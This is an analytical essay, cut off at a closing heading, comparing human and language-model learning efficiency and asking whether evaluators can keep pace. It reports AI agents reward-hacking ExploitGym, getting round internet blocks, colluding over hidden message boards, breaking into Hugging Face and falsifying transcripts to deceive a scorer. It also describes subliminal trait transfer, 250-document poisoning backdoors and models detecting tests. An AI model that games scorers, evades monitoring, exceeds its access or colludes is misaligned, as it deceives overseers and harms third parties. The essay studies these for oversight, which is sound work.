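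Progress on the challenge has slowed. In the third round, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' baselines, which included the previous year's winning method. The fourth round is part of a 2026 conference. One entry, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, lets the model learn how to divide words into tokens. The model scored 78 per cent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, better than plain GPT-2 but well below GPT-BERT.

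### Evolution as training

Children may need less data because of what they inherit through evolution. Frank mentions theories that infants are born with some understanding of objects and other people, or with brain wiring that helps them acquire it quickly. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum similarly says in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that humans are "intelligent from the start". Some people go further and call evolution our pretraining, which would make it unfair to compare a model's training with a single human life.

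Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller, because each of its three billion letters is one of four and needs only two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Patel puts the number of synapses at 100 trillion, which is about 17,000 for every bit of genome, so the genome can't record how strong each one should be. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define the errors that learning reduces. He thinks the equivalent of training the weights happens during each person's life.

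His argument works against inherited weights, but people could still inherit useful assumptions, which may take up very little space. In the Bayesian calculation for the invented words, a better prior could cut the number of examples from sixteen to four. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's entire knowledge of English grammar takes up about 700 bits. Evolution could therefore explain much of the human advantage without storing anything like a trained model. It would still be an advantage, because a child born today needs fewer words than a model does.

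### Sights, sounds and conversation

Kokotajlo responded to the data gap by pointing out that people also see and hear the world. Patel estimates that including the senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens has had 100 to 10,000 times as much data as a person with 10 to 100 billion. This gap is much smaller than before, but converting sights into tokens is largely guesswork.

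Patel doesn't think sensory data makes the difference, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no source for either claim, and the second seems to undercount signed conversation. The first shows only that people can do without one particular sense, not all of them, since a blind child still hears and handles things and a deaf child still sees. Frank's lower estimate is better evidence that the number of words matters little, because children who hear a tenth as much speech as others can still learn the rules of a new board game.

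Researchers have started to give models more of what a child experiences. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* describes a simple network that in 2024 learned to connect some words with objects, using footage from one baby's head camera that contained about 250,000 words. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* reports that current models did poorly on a later challenge, EgoBabyVLM, which used about a thousand hours of such video. At 12 waking hours a day, that is less than three months of a baby's life, so the test can't show what models would learn from years of video.

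Children also influence what they learn from. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland notes that they crawl towards new toys and point at things that interest them. To imitate part of this, BabyLM's third round let a larger model correct or score the smaller one's writing. Charpentier and colleagues found this less effective than ordinary pretraining. The only model entered in the track for training on pictures as well as text did worse than the baselines, but one of the event's award-winning papers described models that beat them.

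GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models learn differently. Sensory experience and conversation may still help children a great deal, but attempts to approximate them in models have had mixed results so far.

### Would a bigger model need less data?

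Larger models learn more from each token, and by Patel's estimates the brain has about 20 times as many synapses as a leading model has weights. Perhaps a large enough model would need no more text than a person. The usual formula for estimating this comes from the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the extra error from limited model size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents a and b as 0.34 and 0.28.

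Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer who has divided a fixed budget in the best way can't gain by exchanging a little data for a slightly larger model. Making the model 1 per cent larger cuts the size term by about 0.34 per cent, and using 1 per cent less data raises the data term by about 0.28 per cent. These changes cancel out when

0.34 × size term = 0.28 × data term,

so the size term is 0.82 times the data term. If we call the data term 1, the two add up to 1.82. In an infinitely large model the size term is zero, and the data term can rise to 1.82 before the loss is as high as it was. Since the data term is B/D^0.28, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

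1.82^(1/0.28) = 8.5.

In general the factor is (1 + b/a)^(1/b), which doesn't depend on E, A, B or the size of the budget.

The constants need checking because the original fit was faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of the training runs from a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that the published constants were rounded too heavily. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit to 217 of the runs.

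| Fit | a | b | Reduction in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.3511 | 0.4587 | 6.2 times |

Patel's figure of about 10 is therefore slightly too high, which favors the models. Reducing 10 trillion tokens by a factor of 8.5 would leave about 1.2 trillion, still almost 6,000 times his human total.

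The calculation assumes that the model was the best size for its budget. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that developers often train a smaller model on more text because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has more to gain from extra weights. With 17 times the optimal number of tokens per weight, for instance, the size term is about twice the data term, and an infinitely large model could match it with about a fiftieth of the data. Patel's example is close to the optimum in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, since he assumes 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens would be 20 per weight.

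An infinitely large model is also far outside the range of the experiments, which used models of up to about 16 billion weights. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the fewest tokens per weight out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. An infinitely large model trained on limited text would have even fewer tokens per weight, so the formula may describe it badly too.

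Even a perfect fit would describe only the kind of training that produced the data. We can use it to estimate roughly how more weights would affect an ordinary transformer, but a different architecture, or a different way of using the same text, could have other constants or follow another formula. Patel concludes that people are on a different curve from current models, which seems right, but the formula is no reason to think that machines must stay on their current curve.

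### Getting more from the same text

Developers have begun to take an interest in this question because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that repeated text is almost as good as new text for up to four passes, and that the benefit then falls quickly.

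*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. The experiments used 200 million tokens, close to Patel's figure for a human lifetime. The researchers combined repeated passes over the text with larger models and strong regularization, which discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its training text. They also trained several models separately and combined their predictions. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens, to match the best result this approach could reach.

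We can't multiply this gain by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula, because part of it already comes from using larger models. The 5.17 is also an extrapolation to unlimited computing power. More practically, a single model one-eighth the size of the combined system kept 83 per cent of the benefit of combining models. In a separate test on mathematical text, the methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as simply continuing pretraining.

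These improvements are large for such simple methods, and they suggest that developers have wasted data because they had plenty of it. But they are small compared with a gap of 50,000. The comparison is also incomplete, because the researchers measured prediction error and scores on a few standard tests, and didn't try to produce a model that could do what an adult can.

### Paying once

A defender of the models can accept all of these figures and reply that a model needs the pretraining data only once. Pretraining gives the model the ability to learn from its prompt, and it may then pick up a task from three examples or, as GPT-6 Astra did, learn a game in fewer moves than the typical tester. Unlike a child, a new copy of the model doesn't have to start from scratch, because it has the same trained weights.

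By Patel's figures, training on 100 trillion tokens takes as many words as raising 500,000 people. If the model then serves 50 million users, that is two million words per user, or 1 per cent of the words used in raising one person. Patel accepts the economic side of this argument. He writes that developers can spread the cost over billions of sessions, so training can be absurdly inefficient and still pay. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before writing a program would not be worth teaching, but a model can read it all and then work for many users at once.

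This is a good answer to the claim that models that need so much data can't be useful. It doesn't show that they learn efficiently, because dividing the cost among many users doesn't reduce the number of training examples. It also assumes that the expensive part ends with pretraining.

Patel's best argument is that models still need a lot of data to learn each new skill after pretraining. Companies pay experts to demonstrate tasks and write marking schemes, and he thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of these experts. His examples, taken from job advertisements, include specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. A common training method then has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. If pretraining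 had taught models to learn as people do, adding a skill should take little extra training.

Job advertisements show that companies buy a lot of this data, but not how much of it a model needs to learn a given skill. Companies may use some of it to make the model reliable at things it can already do, or to teach it a house style. A few examples in the prompt can also replace thousands in training, as in Hu and colleagues' maths experiment. A fair test of Patel's claim would be to teach educated adults and a pretrained model a skill absent from the model's training data, and count how many examples each needed to reach the same standard.

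For a skill that many people use, the extra training may not matter much commercially. If expert examples cost a million dollars and the model uses the skill ten million times, the examples add ten cents to each use. Developers can also reuse the examples to train the next model, so they don't have to pay the experts again. But if the model used the skill only a hundred times, the examples would cost $10,000 per use, and hiring someone who can learn on the job would almost certainly be cheaper.

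Sharing also doesn't help with knowledge that only one workplace has. A new employee may learn in a week which supplier delivers late and which manager wants to see a draft first. A model can use this information if someone puts it in the context, but other copies of the model don't receive it, and most would have no use for it.

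## Patterns that models learn and evaluators do not see

An evaluator, meaning anyone who tests a model or reviews its training data, can fall behind the model in two ways. The model may need fewer examples to spot a pattern that both can see, or it may respond to a signal that people can't perceive. Suppose all the fraudulent invoices in a training set have odd reference numbers. If a model learns this after ten invoices and a reviewer after fifty, the model learns faster. But if the clue is a statistical property that nobody can detect by reading, more invoices won't help the reviewer, and comparing learning speeds makes little sense.

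For the patterns that worry them most, researchers have rarely tested people and models on the same material.

### A preference hidden in numbers

The clearest case of a signal that people can't perceive is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025 and published in Nature in April 2026. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest, without ever showing it the instruction about owls.

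The Spanish news agency EFE reported on the Nature paper in *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student and the teacher favoured owls, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite. The researchers saw large increases for ten animals and trees. When the teacher had harmful tendencies, its students encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

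The numbers can carry a preference because the instruction slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured this change for each list:

gap = log probability of the list with the owl instruction - average log probability with neutral instructions

Lists from a teacher with the instruction have a positive gap on average, but a single list's gap can be negative. A list's gap only weakly predicted how one training step on it would change the student, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. The researchers then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's gap and the change in its student was 0.77 to 0.85. The preference builds up from many small changes, few of which matter much alone. A person can't see the gap by reading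 a list, because calculating it requires the model's own probabilities.

### Why the models must be related

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same base model. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), the theorem shows that one small enough training step on any text the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

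In a toy model with two weights, a and b, the output on a number task is a + b, and b also sets the strength of the model's preference for owls. A teacher and a student start with both weights at zero. Raising the teacher's b to 0.1 raises its output on the number task to 0.1, while the student's stays at 0. Training the student to match the teacher's output by gradient descent raises the student's two weights equally, because they contribute equally to the output. When each reaches 0.05, the student matches the teacher on the number task and has half of the teacher's preference for owls.

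The same argument works for any number of weights. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how each weight affects the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately Jd. A step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The product of this change with d is

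η × |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher unless their outputs are already the same.

In a student with a different base model, the weights that affect numbers may be unrelated to owls. Consistent with this, EFE reports that the effect occurs mainly when both models derive from the same model, and Liu, Dong and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which a preference did pass between different models when the teacher had answered a broad range of questions.

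The theorem covers only a single small training step, and a student's weights can move closer to the teacher's without the student showing the teacher's preference. The theorem also isn't useful when the teacher differs from the student only in its instructions, because their weights are then identical.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts give a separate argument for that case. The student's average training error equals the randomness in the teacher's replies plus a penalty for any mismatch between the two models' probabilities. Under mild assumptions, if we gave the student an instruction instead of changing its weights, only the teacher's instruction would bring the penalty to zero. Training on the lists therefore rewards the student for behaving as if it had received that instruction.

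### Finding the signal with another model

If the lists identify the instruction that produced them, a search should be able to recover that instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested this with lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They searched for an instruction that would help the original model predict the lists. None of the seven existing search methods they used named the animal in any of its 20 attempts. In one method, GPT-5.4-mini looked at examples from the data and proposed instructions, much as a human reviewer might. For the cat data, it came up with a "strict numeric puzzle solver".

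Their own method identified the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It first finds a set of vectors that works like an instruction, then asks the model to put them into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. For the cat lists, it produced an instruction describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The method could even recover the animal from data that had failed to change a student's preference.

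Egan and colleagues look for the signal in the student's weights instead. They fine-tune copies of one model on different datasets from the same teacher and compare the changes. A skill such as coding should change the weights more in some copies than in others, while a hidden preference should change them all similarly. The researchers isolate the consistent part of the change and exaggerate it until the model starts mentioning the preferred animal in answers about other things. They don't need to know the preference in advance. But the calculation always returns something, so a person still has to decide whether it is a hidden preference. The published tests also covered only animals.

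Both methods need access to the student's base model. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, suggests why reading the data isn't enough. Long and Paulo used uniformly random numbers, with no teacher. They estimated how training on each number would affect the model's choice of favourite animal, then trained the model again while ignoring some of the numbers that pushed it away from, say, elephants. This changed its answer. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs that used the same recipe with a different random seed, so there is no fixed code for "elephant" that a reviewer could learn.

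No one seems to have tested whether people can guess the animal from the lists. Subliminal learning is therefore evidence of a signal that people can't see, but not of who learns faster. The student also learns slowly by most standards, since the usual experiment takes 10,000 lists to teach it one preference.

### A fragile effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to these results in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

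The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One Qwen model trained on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training. The figure was 12.9 per cent when the questions came without the standard introduction that had preceded every training example ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud").

The paper's title probably goes too far. Hu, Koyejo and Potts got stronger effects by training only the vectors that represent the model's tokens instead of using the usual LoRA method, and this worked even in models that had previously shown no effect. Nief and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the effect has been most consistent, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works. Still, their results make subliminal learning look like an unreliable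 way for a preference to spread. A reviewer could also miss the preference by testing the student with a different introduction from the one used in training.

### A fact that no document states

A model can also learn something from evidence that is readable but scattered. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between unnamed places and known cities. One statement gave the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements identified it, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away.

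A person with a globe could solve this as a geometry problem. The distance to Sydney puts the city on a circle around Sydney. The distance to a second city gives another circle, which normally crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which of the two is right. The researchers added noise to the distances, so a person might need a few more to be sure.

GPT-3.5 was trained on 5,045 examples for each of five hidden cities. Afterwards, with none of the examples in its context and no chance to reason step by step, it named a hidden city correctly 56 per cent of the time. It could also use what it had learned to choose a typical food of the city, giving the correct one an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries.

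The researchers did not optimise the number of examples, so GPT-3.5 may not have needed all 5,045. Even so, the result isn't evidence that the model learns faster than people. The researchers didn't test people, but someone who had the statements side by side and knew what to look for should need only a handful. The model's advantage is that it doesn't have to be told to look for the city. It worked out the city while being trained to predict distances, whereas a reviewer who checked the statements one at a time would see only facts about geography.

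The evidence can be even harder to notice when it is statistical. In another task, GPT-3.5 models were trained on the results of individual tosses of coins that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. According to the researchers, telling these coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models gave poor direct answers, but the probabilities they assigned to those answers were enough to identify the right coin in 22 of 24 cases. A person who thought to count the heads could do as well.

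Later work extended this from facts about the world to facts about the model. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites Betley and colleagues (2025) as finding that models can infer and describe the behaviour they are being trained to show. For example, a model fine-tuned to pick risky bets might call itself a risk-taker even though no training example describes it that way. An evaluator could ask the model what it has learned, which would help if the answer is honest.

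Treutlein and colleagues studied whether developers can keep a dangerous fact from a model by deleting every sentence that states it. Their results suggest that the model may still infer the fact if enough indirect evidence remains. They cautioned that 2024 models were unreliable on harder versions of the tasks and unlikely to manage the complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both attempted, so that caution may not hold for current models.

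### A few hundred documents

Some patterns are hard to find only because there is so much other text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents in each model's training data.

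With 250 malicious documents in their training data, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger and otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the backdoor didn't work. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. But the 250 documents worked about equally well in the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens, and the largest, where they made up only 0.00016 per cent. In fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of malicious examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

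Models often need dozens or hundreds of exposures to learn an ordinary fact, so 250 malicious documents is not a surprisingly low number. It is more surprising that the amount of other text made so little difference. The documents were about 20 times further apart in the largest model's training data than in the smallest's, which should have left more time for forgetting. Larger models learn more from each exposure, which may have compensated. But the backdoor also worked about equally well when models of the same size were trained on different amounts of ordinary text. In a separate experiment, however, a backdoor slowly weakened after the malicious examples stopped.

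Souly and colleagues measured what models learned and did not ask people to look for the malicious documents. A person who opened one might immediately notice something wrong, and would then have needed only one example, compared with more than a hundred for the model. But finding one would be hard, because only about one token in 620,000 of the largest model's data came from a malicious document. A reviewer who randomly sampled passages as long as those documents would have to read about 430,000 to have an even chance of finding one.

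Testing the finished model may not help either, because it behaves normally unless someone happens to use the trigger. But the largest model in the study was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents would teach a leading model something more complicated.

### Telling a test from real use

Evaluators can also leave patterns in their own tests. If a model can tell from these patterns that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the results misleading.

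Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models which was which, wording the question up to five ways for each transcript. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

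Part of this may come from clues that have little to do with testing. About three-quarters of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56 per cent of the real ones, which included more coding sessions. A program that labelled every chat a test would score 0.60. The models also rated transcripts written by Claude as more realistic than those written by other models. The identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none.

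The answers also depended heavily on the question. On two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the likely motivation behind the conversation, but did so about 90 per cent of the time or more when asked about the conversation's origin. It is therefore hard to tell from these answers whether the model "knew" that the tasks were tests.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the model's explicit remarks about being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so such figures are a lower limit on how often models recognise tests.

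More realistic tests seem to make models less suspicious. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a person read test transcripts and rated from 0 to 1 how aware the model seemed of being tested. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.53 in the ordinary tests and 0.20 in more realistic ones, but these averages come from only 16 and 9 transcripts. The ratings also don't show whether a person would have recognised the tests, since they measure only how suspicious the model seemed.

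*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) is the only study here that tested models and people on the same kind of transcripts. The best model scored 0.83, below a simple human baseline of 0.92. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, but on a different set of transcripts, so we can't tell whether models have caught up since.

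## Whether evaluators can keep up

The worry about oversight rests on three premises:

1. Models pick up some regularities faster than people do.
2. Evaluators never intended some of these regularities, or don't know that they exist.
3. Evaluators find them by slower means, such as reading samples of a model's output or designing a new test.

If all three are true, there will be periods in which a model's behaviour has changed and nobody responsible for it has noticed.

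The first premise holds for short lessons given in the prompt, as the chess experiment showed. But models were slower than people when they had to learn by changing their weights. This weakens the argument, which is mostly about lasting changes.

The conclusion may still be true, because it depends more on the evaluators' speed than on the model's. Suppose a model acquires a bad habit on day 1 of training and evaluators discover it on day 60, 59 days later. If the model had learned a tenth as fast, it would have acquired the habit on day 10, and the habit would still have gone unnoticed for 50 days. If the evaluators had instead worked twice as fast, they would have discovered it on day 30, after 29 days.

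### Habits that training rewarded

Subliminal learning and test recognition, both observed under controlled conditions, support the second premise. A case with worse consequences occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do.

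In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes reviewing the training records of the models involved. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. As training went on, they increasingly cheated and probed parts of the computer system that they had no reason to touch. One agent had to set a particular time on a social-media post, but the interface it was given had no way to do this. The agent went outside the interface, changed the time and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely.

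During one of these training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as messages that shared data, became much more frequent. Anyone who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

OpenAI discovered these trends only afterwards, when it knew what to look for. They are good evidence that the models learned something their developers didn't intend, but not that they learned it quickly, because the rates rose over the course of training and OpenAI doesn't say how many rewarded examples this took. A person who read the record of the social-media task might have seen the problem at once. But OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on the coding agents its staff used, and had paid less attention to training and test runs.

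### Two delays in 2026

OpenAI's report gives dates for what happened before and after the break-in:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training receives an impossible task and tries to get round the block on internet access |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for each other in a shared software store |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the message board and some forbidden internet access |
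| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the software store, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
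| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

After the break-in ended, OpenAI took seven days to connect it with its own agents. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

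The second case took longer. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 18 June, agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. OpenAI knew about this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 of those days.

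These delays reflect OpenAI's monitoring and decisions rather than how fast its agents learned. Staff had seen the first message board 55 days before OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents. In June they had an alert and knew its source, but decided that the test didn't have to stop. In July they found a serious intrusion, yet the incident-response leaders still didn't understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents that learned more slowly could have set off the same alerts and received the same response.

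OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so detecting the same incident in hindsight is an easy test.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt, within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task.

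OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Their account explains more, because agents that could already produce every answer had little need to steal solutions. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had earned their answers honestly, and were looking for a way to fool it.

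The agents found one weakness in the test within hours but misunderstood another part of it for days. They believed OpenAI had built a check that would stop them from submitting the answers they already had. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never built one, so the agents could have submitted those answers. Their speed is hard to compare with a person's because so many of them were working at once.

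### Tests with mistakes in them

An evaluator has to know what a model should have learned to notice that it has learned the wrong thing. ExploitGym is an example of what can happen when evaluators don't know this. Some of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the flaw that the agent is supposed to exploit can't be exploited. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, though some of these may just be very hard. Those 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So mistakes in the test helped cause the behaviour that evaluators then failed to notice.

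Better-known tests have similar flaws. FrontierMath consists of very difficult maths problems written by mathematicians. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of its hardest tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. By then developers had been reporting scores on that tier for about eleven months. An error in a problem doesn't always change its answer, but the specialists who wrote the problems and the other specialists who reviewed them had missed these errors.

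SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks that people screened before release. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about one in six of all 500 tasks, even if the other 362 have no faults. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model could therefore fail a task because the test is faulty, or pass it because it remembers the problem from training.

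OpenAI found these faults by starting from the tasks that models failed, which is an efficient way to search. When several strong models give a different answer from the official one, the official answer is worth rechecking. The method can't find mistakes that the models share with the test's writers, because the models' answers then match the official ones.

### Checking 722 manuscripts

Unlike test questions, new research has no official answers to check against. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. OpenAI said a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

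Some checking was quick. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

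Most of the work will take longer. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 have none. One mathematician checking one of these a week would need more than four years. Many mathematicians can share the checking, but only a few people may be qualified to judge a result in a narrow specialty. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

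Bad writing adds to the delay. Infobae also mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. The advisory group OpenAI consulted said that publication is only the start of the process and that people need time to understand the work (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026).

Computers can do part of the checking quickly. OpenAI said that its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that translating the solution into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. But a proof that passes in Lean may differ from the one people read.

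Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The claim is that

x³ - x² - x + 1

is never negative when x is at least -1. This is true, because the expression equals (x - 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that used (x - 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is negative at x = 0, and asked for a Lean version of that argument. The model silently used the right factors, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the check had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

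They found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. The theorem may still be true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Readers can rely on the Lean code to know whether the theorem is true, provided that it states the theorem correctly, but they still have to read the written argument if they want to build on it.

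Mathematical work is easier to check than work in most other fields, which have nothing like Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. No program can certify a diagnosis or a legal opinion this way.

### Reading what the model reads

One reply to the oversight argument is that a model can learn in context only from text, which people can also read. The Hugging Face case partly supports this. OpenAI says the models reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the scorer, and the messages showed what the models were planning.

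The difficulty is the amount of text. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, and reading 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take 194 hours. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They used an estimated $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

The text can also be hard to interpret. One message put a question, two agents' names and the state of a task into a single string of capitals and underscores. The investigators were sometimes unsure what a passage of reasoning meant. Outsiders may see even less, because OpenAI allowed the published report to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, and GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the official ARC-AGI-3 test. If models come to reason in private shorthand, or developers hide more of the reasoning, this reply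 will be much weaker.

Evaluators also need to trust the records they read. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but an evaluator needs to know which records an agent can alter.

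### When the session ends

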